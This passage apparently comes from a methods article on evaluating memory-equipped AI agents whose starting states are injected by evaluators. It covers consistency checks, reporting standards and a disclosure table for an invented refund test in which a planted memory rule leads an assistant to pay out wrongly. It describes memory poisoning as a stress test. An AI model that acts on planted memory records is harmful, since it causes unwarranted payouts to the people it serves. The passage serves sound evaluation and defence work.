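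A program can also check whether memory, environment and timestamps agree. Every order that a record mentions should exist in the order database, and no record should be older than the conversation it came from. SENTINEL checks for records that cite more earlier runs than the store contains, and the same test would catch a planted note about "15 previous refunds" in a store that contains only three.

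A result from Flynt suggests that evaluators shouldn't leave this check to a language model reading the transcript. Two models scored an agent's answer 0.85 and 0.9, although the agent had never opened the page that contradicted it. A check of the agent's tool log scored it zero. But a tool log shows only what the agent looked up, so evaluators who paste a record into the context window have to keep their own list of what they inserted.

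### What should a report disclose?

Published standards cover clean, repeatable setups in more detail than the origin of a starting state. In their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, Zhu and colleagues tell benchmark developers to clear leftover data before each task, freeze the setup at release and verify that it is correct. Developers should also report the capability under test, known flaws and their effects, statistical significance and baselines. None of the ten benchmarks the researchers assessed met every reporting criterion. The checklist has no item on how developers produced a starting state or whether an agent could reach it.

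Its rule about leftover data also needs adapting for agents with memory. Clearing the store between Monday's session and Thursday's would remove the memory that the evaluator wants to test, so the reset should come between complete runs.

Benchmark developers use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) follows its three parts to report how the developers built each task environment, kept test data away from the agent and measured variation between runs. It names the lack of a human baseline as the main gap. A memory benchmark could similarly report where its starting states came from.

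*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents draft voluntary practices for evaluating language models and agents. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft tells evaluators to document protocol settings and qualify their claims. It also warns that prompt format and conditions in the task environment can change results.

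In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for third-party evaluators. It recommends that test conditions reflect real use as far as is practical, but it does not cover agent tests or tests of how models tend to behave. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate external validity, internal validity and reproducibility. External validity is the most relevant of these to injected states, because an evaluator can hardly demonstrate it without explaining how the state relates to real use.

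Zhu and Cai argue that a result belongs to a whole configured system, including the model, its memory, how the software builds the context, and the environment. They warn against treating conversation context, stored memories and saved task records as interchangeable, so evaluators should report which of these they changed. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* recommends a new audit whenever the task environment, the software that runs the agent or the scoring changes. For an injected state, a new model or write path is also a good reason to repeat the checks.

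The following list fills the gap in these standards, with invented entries for the refund test.

| What to disclose | Refund example |
|---|---|
| The claim and the type of rate | With the €500 rule in memory, the assistant pays out wrongly in 12% of runs. This is a conditional rate. |
| Where the evaluator intervened | One record added to the memory store. The test skips the original conversation and the write path, but not retrieval. |
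| Who wrote the inserted text and metadata | A person wrote the rule, and a script set its source and date. |
| What else the state contained | 400 records from replayed sessions, including the €100 rule, and a matching order database |
| Evidence that the state is reachable, or the access an attacker needs | The bare rule appeared in 10 of 1,000 replays of the recall conversation. |
| How the evaluator chose the later requests | Refund requests above €100, drawn at random from last year's log |
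| Numbers of states and runs, including discarded ones | 100 stores, ten runs from each, none discarded |
| Results at each stage, with intervals | Retrieval returned the rule in 90% of runs, and the assistant followed it in 13% of those. The report gives a 95% interval for each rate. |
| Checks against states the agent reached itself | Wrong payouts fell to 6% with the assistant's own records, because retrieval found them less often. |
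| Versions and reset procedure | Model, memory system and system prompt named, with a fresh copy of the store before each run |
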